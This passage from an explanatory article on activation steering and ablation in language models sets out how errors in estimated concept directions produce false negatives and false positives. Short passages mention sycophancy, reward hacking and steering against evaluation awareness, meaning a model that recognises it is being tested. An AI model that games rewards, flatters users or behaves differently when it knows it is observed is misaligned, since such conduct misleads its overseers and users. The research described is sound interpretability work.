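# How errors in concept directions carry over into ablation and steering

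## What is a concept direction, and how is it used to change a model?

A concept direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as positive sentiment, truthfulness or the language of a text. To test what the model's internal representations do, researchers remove the direction from the model's computation (ablation) or push the computation along it (steering) and see whether the model behaves differently. They also study safety-related concepts this way, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whatever the facts, and evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

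Researchers always estimate the direction from a limited set of example texts. A poor estimate can make an important concept seem to have no effect. It can also lead them to credit the concept with an effect that something else caused.

### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process these lists through a stack of layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running sum is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model decodes it into a prediction of the next token. An activation is the list the model holds at one layer for one token. It is a vector, a point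 in a space with one dimension per number. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, these vectors have 1,600 dimensions. Because later layers work from the running sum, editing the vector at one layer can change everything the model computes afterwards.

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the reason for looking at directions in this space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its present form to a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

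$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j ,$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for text $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the degree to which property $j$ is present in the text, and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. The activation for an angry French sentence would then contain some amount of an "anger" direction, some amount of a "French" direction, and a great deal else.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature works this way, has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Steering and ablation require only that the concept under study has a direction, but even this has to be checked case by case. Lee and colleagues point out that the main theoretical results cover only a model's last layer, while most interventions act on middle layers. The concept that has a direction may also differ from the one that seems natural to the researcher. Lee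 and colleagues cite an experiment on a small model trained on the board game Othello, in which probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were 62–75% accurate. When the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%.

The standard measure of how close two directions are is the cosine of the angle between them. For unit vectors (vectors of length 1), this equals their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The cosine is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or 0.025 for GPT-2-XL. Below, $v$ is the true unit vector of a concept, $\hat v$ is the estimate of it, and $\theta$, the angle error, is the angle between them. Nobody can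 observe $v$ directly in a real model, so $\theta$ can't be measured directly either.

### Three ways to obtain a direction

The most common estimate is the **difference in means**. Researchers collect texts that contain the concept and texts that lack it, average the activations in each set, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1:

$$\hat v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}.$$

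In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues compute the vector from carefully matched pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, which matches the behaviour of interest in one text and its opposite in the other. The researchers record the activation at that letter, subtract within each pair and average the differences over hundreds of pairs, hoping that everything unrelated to the behaviour cancels. They keep the length of the resulting vector, which the formula above discards. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes vectors computed from only 50 synthetic texts on each side.

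Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that adding the mean difference to the "without" activations brings them closer to their "with" partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, steering with the mean difference also worked best for most behaviours. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, it raised the average probability of the target answer to 85.7%, compared with 79.5% for a classifier's weights. But the theorem is about distances between activations, and the mean difference includes anything else that differs on average between the two sets of texts, along with the concept.

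A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to read the concept from activations. It usually computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and offset $b$ to make $p$ match the labels. The direction is then $\hat v = w/\lVert w \rVert$. Li and colleagues trained one probe for each attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens, to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was 83.3% accurate on answers not used in training, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe's direction can differ from the mean difference. If a concept shifts two coordinates equally and one of them is very noisy, the mean difference weights both equally, while the probe relies mostly on the less noisy one.

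The third source needs no labels at the start. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions out of a large learned stock:

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad h \approx Dz + c.$$

Here the function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and $U$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ are learned. Each column of $D$ is a direction called an SAE feature, and researchers decide what it stands for after training. One way to build a direction for a behaviour is to compare how strongly each feature responds to texts with the behaviour and to neutral texts, then use the features with the largest gaps. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) does this because such a direction should be less mixed up with unrelated attributes than a difference in means.

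Benchmark results for that expectation are mixed. Shi and colleagues review a 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues, which scored steered text from two Gemma-2 models on fluency, instruction following and presence of the concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, difference in means scored 0.239 and SAE features 0.165, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. In 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen used better labels to choose the SAE features and got much better results, though still worse than prompting. A good part of the SAE features' poor performance therefore came from how they were chosen.

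Different methods can find similar directions for a concept, but they don't always. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used five methods to look for a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The directions from the difference in means and the probe had a cosine of 0.991, an angle of about 8 degrees. The least similar pair had a cosine of 0.726, about 43 degrees, and a random direction had a cosine of at most 0.024 with any of the five. Tigges and colleagues took the five to be noisy approximations of one direction. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since all five came from the same template sentences and could share an error. For corrigibility, Im and Li later found that a method based on the direction of greatest variation gave a vector nearly perpendicular to the one along which the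 two sets of activations differed.

### Steering and ablation

Three formulas cover most of the interventions. Each takes an activation $h$ and replaces it with $h'$ while the model is running:

- steering: $h' = h + \alpha \hat v$
- directional ablation: $h' = h - \hat v(\hat v \cdot h)$
- mean ablation: $h' = h - \hat v(\hat v \cdot (h - \mu))$

The steering strength is $\alpha$, and negative steering uses a negative $\alpha$ to suppress the concept. The dot product $\hat v \cdot h$ measures how much of $h$ lies along the direction. Directional ablation sets this amount to zero, while mean ablation sets it to $\hat v \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ is the average activation over some body of text.

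Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions, and the average activation is (4, 7) for texts with the concept and (1, 3) for texts without it. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $\hat v$ = (0.6, 0.8). With equal numbers of both kinds of text, the mean activation $\mu$ is (2.5, 5). If a new text has the activation $h$ = (5, 5), its amount along the direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.

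| Intervention | Calculation | $h'$ | Amount along $\hat v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Steering, $\alpha = 2$ | (5, 5) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | (6.2, 6.6) | 9 |
| Negative steering, $\alpha = -2$ | (5, 5) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| Directional ablation | (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Mean ablation | (5, 5) − 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) | (4.1, 3.8) | 5.5 |

In every row, the part of the activation perpendicular to $\hat v$ stays the same. The last two rows set the component along $\hat v$ to different values. Texts without the concept average 3 along this direction, and texts with it average 8. Directional ablation sets this component to 0, which is lower than in a typical text without the concept. Mean ablation sets it to 5.5, halfway between the two averages, where it doesn't indicate which group the text belongs to.

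Steering strengths from different papers are not directly comparable because the papers define them differently. Panickssery and colleagues multiply a difference vector without first rescaling it to a fixed length. Li and colleagues measure strength in standard deviations of the activations along the direction. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) sets the push at 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the activation's length. On that scale, $\alpha = 2$ in the example would be 28%.

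*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces steering back to 2020, when Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to adjust a model's activations. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model, running a new optimisation for each vector. Turner and colleagues' method, Activation Addition, needs no optimisation because it takes its vector from a single pair of prompts. When they added the vector for "Love" minus "Hate", the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful". Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention shifted the outputs of selected attention heads in Alpaca, an early chat model. This raised its share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% but made it somewhat less helpful. Panickssery and colleagues then used hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise and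 tested seven behaviours on Llama 2. Their sycophancy vector visibly changed free-form answers in the 7-billion-parameter model but had little effect on multiple-choice questions in the 13-billion-parameter one. There, both adding and subtracting the vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 and 0.56 respectively. Later results from the Gemma-2 benchmark show that plain difference-in-means steering can fall well short of prompting.

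### From a changed direction to a cause

Researchers intervene on a model because reading a concept from its activations does not show that the model uses the concept. Shi and colleagues note that a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights. An intervention is supposed to test whether the model uses the concept. If changing only the direction changes the behaviour, then the behaviour depends on the concept, whereas the model did not need the concept if its behaviour stays the same after the direction is removed.

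Tigges and colleagues provided evidence for a sentiment direction by ablating it while a model classified movie reviews. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy, a loss that would take a perfect two-way classifier from 100% to 62%. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) have since applied the approach to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model from Anthropic, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They found emotion directions that, according to Khan and colleagues' summary, affect the model's preferences, sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task).

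Khan and colleagues' experiment shows that a probe can read information accurately from directions that the model itself may use little. Using eight emotion directions in two small Qwen2.5 models, a probe could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89% and 91% accuracy. Removing the space those directions span lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing a random space did. On movie reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, to keep the comparison fair, the researchers scaled the emotion removal to disturb the activations as much as the random removal did, so much of the emotion component may have remained.

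The conclusions that can be drawn from removing a direction also depend on what the experimenter measures. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a sentiment axis from three language models lowered the accuracy of a separate classifier reading the altered activations by 5 to 37 points, compared with at most 0.88 points for random directions. This shows that the classifier relied on the axis, but not whether the models relied on it for their own answers.

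The causal argument assumes that the intervention changes the whole concept and nothing else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls the first requirement completeness and the second selectivity. An imprecise direction can fail both, and it undermines the causal inference in three ways.

Partial removal produces a false negative. If $\hat v$ misses part of the true direction, ablation leaves some of the concept in place, and later layers can still use it. The behaviour then does not change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model never relied on the concept.

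**Off-target effects** produce a false positive. If $\hat v$ overlaps with the direction of another concept, the intervention changes that concept too. For example, intervening on a sentiment direction that also encodes formality could change an answer only because it changed the formality. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that when removing property A and removing property B change behaviour equally, the change alone doesn't show which property the model was using.

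**Generic degradation** produces the other false positive. Any large enough disturbance makes a model less coherent and less capable, whatever its direction. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones made the text worse. If a model misbehaves more often after strong steering against evaluation awareness, it may have stopped recognising the test, or it may just have become worse at following its instructions.

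Intervening more strongly, with a larger $\alpha$ or more directions at once, can reduce the problem of partial removal, but it also moves neighbouring concepts further and disturbs the model more. Trying to avoid the false negative this way therefore makes both false positives more likely.

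## How far off is an estimated direction, and why?

If researchers use too few texts, chance differences between the texts can affect the average and move the estimated direction away from the true one. More data reduces this sampling error. The estimate can also have a systematic error, for example if the texts with the concept are longer than the texts without it, so that the direction partly reflects length. Adding more texts of the same kind does not reduce this error.

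### Sampling error

A simple model gives the size of the sampling error in a difference in means. Suppose the average activation over all texts with the concept differs from the average over all texts without it by $m v$, where $v$ is a unit vector along the true direction and $m$ is the distance between the two averages. Within each group, activations vary independently in each of $d$ dimensions, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Researchers sample $n$ texts from each group.

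Averaging $n$ texts reduces the variance in each dimension from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/n$, and subtracting one average from the other adds the two variances. The computed difference is therefore

$$\hat\mu_+ - \hat\mu_- = m v + e ,$$

where $e$ is a random error with variance $2\sigma^2/n$ in each dimension. Summed over all dimensions, its expected squared length is $2d\sigma^2/n$. Because $e$ is random, it is almost perpendicular to $v$, so $m v$ and $e$ are nearly the two short sides of a right triangle, with the computed difference as the long side. Its squared length is about $m^2 + 2d\sigma^2/n$. The cosine of the angle error is $m$ divided by the long side, which gives

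$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{2d\sigma^2}{n m^2}} .$$

The error in each dimension is tiny, but there are thousands of dimensions. With $d = 4096$, the width of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and $m = 4\sigma$, the fraction in the formula is $512/n$.

| Texts per group ($n$) | Cosine | Angle error | Accuracy along $\hat v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 66° | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 36° | 95% |
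| 10,000 | 0.98 | 13° | 97% |

The accuracy is for a classifier that projects new texts onto $\hat v$ and sets its threshold halfway between the two groups. With the true direction, its accuracy would be 98%. With 1,000 texts per group, the estimated direction classifies texts almost as accurately as the true one, even though it is 36 degrees off. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an estimated direction is close to the true one. With 50 texts per group, a number some researchers use, the cosine between the two directions would be only 0.30.

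Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, so $d\sigma^2$ is replaced by $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. If a few dimensions account for most of the variance, the error lies mostly along them, and its direction is no longer uniformly random. With matched pairs of texts, whatever both texts share cancels before the averaging, and the trace of the covariance of the pair differences replaces $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$. This trace is smaller when the texts in a pair have a lot in common.

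Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) tested how the error falls with more data in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. "Concept activation vector" is the usual name for a concept direction in research on image classifiers. Their method compares examples of a concept with random reference examples. They varied the number of reference examples, $N$, from 10 to 300 and computed 50 vectors at each size. The total variance of the vectors fell roughly as $1/N$ in models for images, tables, text and combined images and text. This held for both probes and the difference in means, whose variance is $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/N$.

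The main experiments kept the concept examples fixed, though. A widely used image collection has about 50 examples per concept on average, and the sampling error from those examples goes into every vector. With more reference examples, the vectors converge on a direction that still contains this error. Wenkmann and Garreau also found that a conclusion can remain unstable after the direction has settled. A common test measures the share of inputs for which a small step along the vector would raise the model's score for a class. In most settings, the variance of this share stopped falling as $N$ grew. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector flips its sign.

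### Stable estimates that disagree with each other

The best evidence that sampling error is often the smaller problem comes from *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), which computed difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same behaviour varied widely between draws of 5 to 30 training samples, but had a cosine above 0.99 with each other when the draws contained 200 to 500. Two independent estimates that each have a cosine of $c$ with a common target have a cosine of about $c^2$ with each other, so this agreement would put each vector within 6 degrees of the average it was converging on. The true angle is somewhat larger, because each dataset has only 1,000 samples and draws this large share many texts, but little sampling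 error was left.

The researchers then tried seven prompt types, which differed in whether the answer letter was already filled in, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and whether five worked examples came first. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. A cosine of 0.07 is an angle of 86 degrees, so if both vectors estimate the same $v$, at least one must be 43 degrees or more away from it, and more data of the same kind would not bring it closer.

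Part of the disagreement is harmless, because the researchers recorded the activation at the answer letter when the prompt included an answer, and just before the model would produce the letter when it didn't. Braun and colleagues point out that the model needs different information at these two points, so there may be no single $v$ for both. But even among the four prompt types with a filled-in answer, cosines went down to 0.25, and only very similar prompt types reached 0.61 to 0.86. All seven types of vector still steered about equally well on average, so good steering results don't show that a vector is close to the concept's direction either.

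Image models have the same problem. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), in which vectors for one concept had low cosine similarity to each other when they came from different sets of images.

### Contrasts that differ in more than the concept

If activations are sums of property directions, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, then every other property that differs between the two groups of texts adds its own direction to the difference in means. With unlimited data the computed difference is

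$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = m v + b, \qquad b = \sum_j \Delta_j w_j ,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the gap between the two groups in the average amount of some other property $j$, and $w_j$ is that property's direction. If $b$ is perpendicular to $v$, it adds to the sampling error like another side of the triangle:

$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n}{m^2}} .$$

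Only the second term in the numerator shrinks with $n$. Suppose that in the example above the other properties add up to a $b$ of length $3\sigma$. The cosine is then 0.39 with 100 texts per group, 0.69 with 1,000 and 0.79 with 10,000. It never gets above 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees.

Unmatched datasets are especially prone to this. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) computed one vector by subtracting activations for answers to general instructions from activations for answers to biomedical research questions. They paired each biomedical activation with its nearest neighbour among the general ones and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. This split the vector into several directions, and steering with each one changed the model's answers in a recognisably different way.

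*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes vectors whose apparent effect came mostly from wording. The researchers compared nine ways of computing a vector for risk-taking in four open models. Vectors computed from instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular task weakly changed both the model's behaviour and its answers to questionnaires about risk. The researchers then removed twelve directions for surface wording, mostly words for quantities, from these vectors. Only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, and it no longer exceeded that of random directions at any strength. Vectors computed from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect. The removal may also have taken out some of the concept, since the size of a bet is part of what makes it risky, but the difference suggests that the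 vectors from instructions depended much more on wording.

The same experiments show that "risk-taking" may not correspond to a single direction. Vectors computed from descriptions of risk-taking and other personality traits had more effect than random directions in 31 of 40 tests on questionnaires, but in none of 40 tests on behaviour. Vectors computed from the model's own choices had an effect in all 16 behavioural tests, but none beyond the random range on questionnaires. The two kinds of vector were nearly perpendicular. A researcher who computes one of them and calls it the risk direction may therefore have precisely estimated something other than what the name suggests.

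Random labeling errors make the estimated direction noisier but don't bias it. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the texts in each of two equal groups belongs in the other group, the difference between the averages shrinks from $m v$ to $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\, m v$ but still points along $v$. Because sampling error is then larger relative to this difference, researchers with 10% wrong labels need about 1.6 times as many texts for the same accuracy.

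Labelling mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. If annotators tend to mark confident false statements as true, the group labelled "true" contains too many confident statements, and the truthfulness direction tilts towards confidence. Labels can also be correct but describe the wrong concept, as in the Othello model, where "black" and "white" worked much worse than "mine" and "yours".

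### Does the vector capture the meaning or the answer letter?

Many steering vectors come from multiple-choice questions, so they may capture the difference between the answer letters as well as the behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, assigned the letters A and B at random so that neither was paired with the behaviour more often than the other. They did the same with "Yes" and "No" for questions with those answers. They then steered two chat models on 40 datasets with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured, for each question, how fast the model's preference for the target answer rose with the multiplier.

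The answer's letter still affected how well steering worked. On a corrigibility dataset, steering towards the corrigible answer worked better when that answer was B, while on a self-awareness dataset it worked better when the target was A. In some datasets, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained a large part of the variation between questions. Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors encode such accidental features. That is possible, but if activations are sums of separate directions, balancing the letters should cancel their contribution to the average. The bias could also arise after the steered layer, if later layers respond more strongly to the same vector when the target answer has a particular letter.

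Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated the meaning of an answer from its letter. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and NormBank, a collection of situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They computed the vectors with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, so a vector from taboo to expected could represent the change in meaning or the change from A to C. They then kept the vector fixed and changed what the letters stood for. The model should move towards whichever letter now means "expected" if steering changes the judgement, but keep moving towards C if steering changes the letter.

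| Meanings of A, B, C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as in training) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The numbers are changes in the log-probability of the target option relative to the option the vector points away from. They are averages over models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. In all five new arrangements, the shift towards the old letter was larger than the shift towards the old meaning. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, since the vectors came from up to 2,048 pairs each. Failure to understand the new arrangements doesn't explain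 the result either. In a larger version of the test, the shift towards the letter was still larger when the researchers kept only questions that the unsteered model answered correctly under all six arrangements. The larger version also varied the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. There the effect depended more on the label's place in its sequence, with Z acting like C, than on the row in which the option appeared. Unlike the other models, Qwen2.5 shifted more towards the meaning than towards the letter.

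To find which part of the vector was responsible, Gao and colleagues then identified a few directions along which small changes most affect the model's preference between option letters. They split the vector into the part that lies along these directions and the rest. The first part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length (a cosine of 0.39 with the whole vector) but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest produced 1.0%. A small component of an estimated direction can therefore account for nearly all of a measured effect. Removing the letter component did not make the vector follow the meaning more, so the remainder was not a clean version of the concept.

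The letter effect also depended on where the researchers recorded the activations. They had recorded them just before the answer, after the list of options. When they instead recorded them at the end of the situation's description, before the options appeared, the effect fell by 98%.

The outcome differs between tasks. On a dataset about logical relations between sentences, three of the four models followed the letter and Qwen2.5 followed the meaning. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements about everyday actions, the average shift followed the meaning in all five new arrangements. A poor multiple-choice result doesn't rule out a real effect. Gao and colleagues retested the sycophancy vectors of Panickssery and colleagues and found that the vectors lowered the preference for the sycophantic option by 0.48 but made free-form answers more sycophantic.

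### Probe weights that cancel noise

Probes also have a systematic error, because the weights that best read a concept usually don't point along the concept's direction. Researchers working with brain recordings had been treating a classifier's weights as a map of where the signal was. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). They distinguish between a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the data, and a *pattern*, which describes how the signal appears in the data.

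In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second sensor from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The signal appears only in the first sensor, so the pattern is (1, 0). The filter and the pattern are 45 degrees apart, even though the classifier makes no mistakes.

For two groups with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear filter is

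$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) .$$

The difference in means gives the pattern, and multiplying it by $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns it away from directions in which the activations are noisy. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues place the group averages at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), with noise that is correlated between the two sensors. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the second sensor gets the larger weight even though it contains no information about the groups by itself. The angle between filter and pattern is 63 degrees. The classifier's output correlates at 0.92 with the correct labels, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone. More data would make the estimate of (1, 2) more precise but would not reduce the angle. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove healthy tissue and miss the region that mattered.

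The same distinction applies to activations. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured the error in estimated directions in image classifiers by adding a concept to the images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. The difference between a model's activations on the same photograph with and without the timestamp approximated the true direction. The difference in means was closer to this direction than the weights of a standard linear classifier were, in all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets, although the classifier separated the two groups better.

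Pahde and colleagues retrained the network to make its output depend less on the estimated timestamp direction. Before the correction, the share of the network's decision that they could trace to the timestamp was 0.62. It fell to 0.26 when they estimated the direction with the difference in means, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 when they used four kinds of classifier.

Other measurements show smaller gaps. Wenkmann and Garreau found very similar directions across methods, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment in GPT-2. Im and Li offer a partial explanation. When a probe's weights start near zero, its first training step gives roughly the difference in means, and later steps can move away from it, especially when there are few examples. How far the probe ends up from the difference in means therefore depends on how long it trains, how strongly it is regularised (held to small weights),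 and how correlated the noise is.

Im and Li also explain why methods based on the direction of greatest variation can fail completely. These methods look for the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most. If every pair differed by exactly $m v$, the differences would not vary, so there would be no such direction to find.

### Concepts that one direction doesn't fit

All the calculations so far assume that the concept has a single direction. If it occupies several dimensions, texts with the concept may move the activation in different directions, and the average of these movements can describe each one poorly.

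Averaging also hides this disagreement. Suppose the pair differences typically have a cosine of only 0.3 with their long-run average. The sampling formula then gives the mean of 250 pairs a cosine of 0.98 with that average, even though this mean is 73 degrees away from the difference in a typical pair. The formula gives the same result whether those large deviations are irrelevant noise or different forms of the concept.

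Braun and colleagues measured agreement among pairs by the cosine between each pair's difference and the mean vector, and found that it predicts how well steering works. In the six datasets that were easiest to steer, the individual differences pointed in similar directions. In the six hardest, they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to the mean. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement went with larger steering effects and with fewer questions on which steering had the opposite effect. Steering had the opposite effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. A second predictor was the gap between the two groups along the vector, divided by their standard deviation. This ratio corresponds to $m/\sigma$ in the sampling formula. Steering was less reliable where the groups overlapped.

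Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes from these results that adding one fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours, because their representation is often not linear. The correlations fit that explanation but don't prove it, since badly matched pairs would also produce scattered differences, even for a concept with a good direction. Tan and colleagues had already found datasets on which steering had almost no effect. They also left open whether the datasets were too poor, the behaviours had no linear representation, or each dataset mixed several behaviours.

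A direction that fits one kind of prompt may not fit another. Tan and colleagues computed vectors from plain questions, then applied them to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that steered well on plain questions tended to steer well with the instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5. But rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, and the average effect was weaker with the instructions, particularly in Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is inconvenient because researchers often want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't normally do.

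### Splitting the estimate into concept and error

Whatever caused the error, any estimate can be written as

$$\hat v = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, w ,$$

where $w$, the error direction, is a unit vector perpendicular to $v$. The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1. In the sampling example with 1,000 texts per group, $\hat v$ consists of 0.81 times the concept direction plus 0.58 times the error direction. With 100 texts the numbers are 0.40 and 0.91, so there is more error than concept in the estimate. For the probe weights (1, 2) of Haufe and colleagues, $v$ is (1, 0), $w$ is (0, 1), and the coefficients are 0.45 and 0.89.

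The angle alone doesn't determine what an intervention along $\hat v$ will do, because $w$ can point in very different directions. Sampling error gives a $w$ that changes with each new sample of texts and lies mostly along the directions in which activations vary most. A confounded contrast gives a $w$ that points towards other properties, such as text length or the letter C, and stays the same with new texts from the same source. Repeating the estimate on fresh data can therefore reveal sampling error, but not a confound that is present in every sample.

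## What does ablation leave behind when the direction is off?

How much of the concept an ablation leaves in place depends on the angle error, and a short calculation gives the amount.

### The size of the residue

Suppose again that the average activations of texts with and without the concept differ by $m v$, and that the estimate is $\hat v = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, w$, where $w$ is the error direction. The gap between the averages has a component of length $m\cos\theta$ along $\hat v$. Directional ablation removes this component and leaves

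$$m v - m\cos\theta\,\hat v = m\sin^2\theta\, v - m\sin\theta\cos\theta\, w .$$

The two parts on the right are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem their sum has length $m\sin\theta$. Mean ablation leaves the same gap, because it only adds the same vector to every activation.

With an angle error of 30 degrees and $m = 4\sigma$, ablation leaves half the gap, a length of $2\sigma$. Its components are $1\sigma$ along $v$ and $1.7\sigma$ along $w$. The two groups did not differ along $w$ before the ablation, so the ablation has moved part of the difference into a direction unrelated to the concept.

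If activations have standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the best linear classifier for two equally large groups is right with probability $\Phi(\text{gap}/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 97.7% before ablation, and a newly trained classifier can still reach 84.1% afterward. The table applies the same formulas to the sampling example with 4,096 dimensions.

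| Texts per group | Angle error | Gap left | Component along $v$ | Best new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66° | 3.7σ | 3.3σ | 97% |
| 1,000 | 36° | 2.3σ | 1.4σ | 88% |
| about 1,500 | 30° | 2.0σ | 1.0σ | 84% |
| 10,000 | 13° | 0.9σ | 0.2σ | 67% |

In the last row, the cosine is 0.98, yet 22% of the gap remains after ablation. For small angles, the residue grows in proportion to the angle, while the cosine drops below 1 only in proportion to the square of the angle. Ablation can therefore leave a residue that a probe can detect even when the cosine is close to 1.

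A classifier trained after ablation can use the whole remaining gap of $m\sin\theta$. The model's later layers have fixed weights, though, and a layer that reads along $v$ gets only $m\sin^2\theta$, which at 30 degrees is a quarter of the original signal. The noise along $v$ also shrinks, from $\sigma$ to $\sigma\sin\theta$, so at this angle the groups are still two standard deviations apart along $v$, compared with four before. A probe can't show whether the layer can use this, because that depends on how strong a signal the layer needs.

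### Why the old probe no longer finds the concept

If the original probe's weights lie along $\hat v$, running it on the altered activations gives no evidence that the concept is gone. Its output will be the same for every text because $\hat v \cdot h'$ is always zero, and this would happen even if $\hat v$ were a random direction. A second probe trained on the original activations isn't much better if its training texts came from the same source, because it will probably share the systematic error of the first, and its direction will then lie close to $\hat v$.

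Training a new probe on the ablated activations can test what ablation leaves behind, but it requires texts that weren't used to estimate $\hat v$. If $\hat v$ is the difference in means for 1,000 texts per group, ablation makes the two groups' mean activations exactly equal on those texts, and a new linear probe trained on them will learn nothing. On new texts from the same source, the means are still $2.3\sigma$ apart, and a probe trained on enough of them can reach 88% accuracy.

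### What complete linear removal requires

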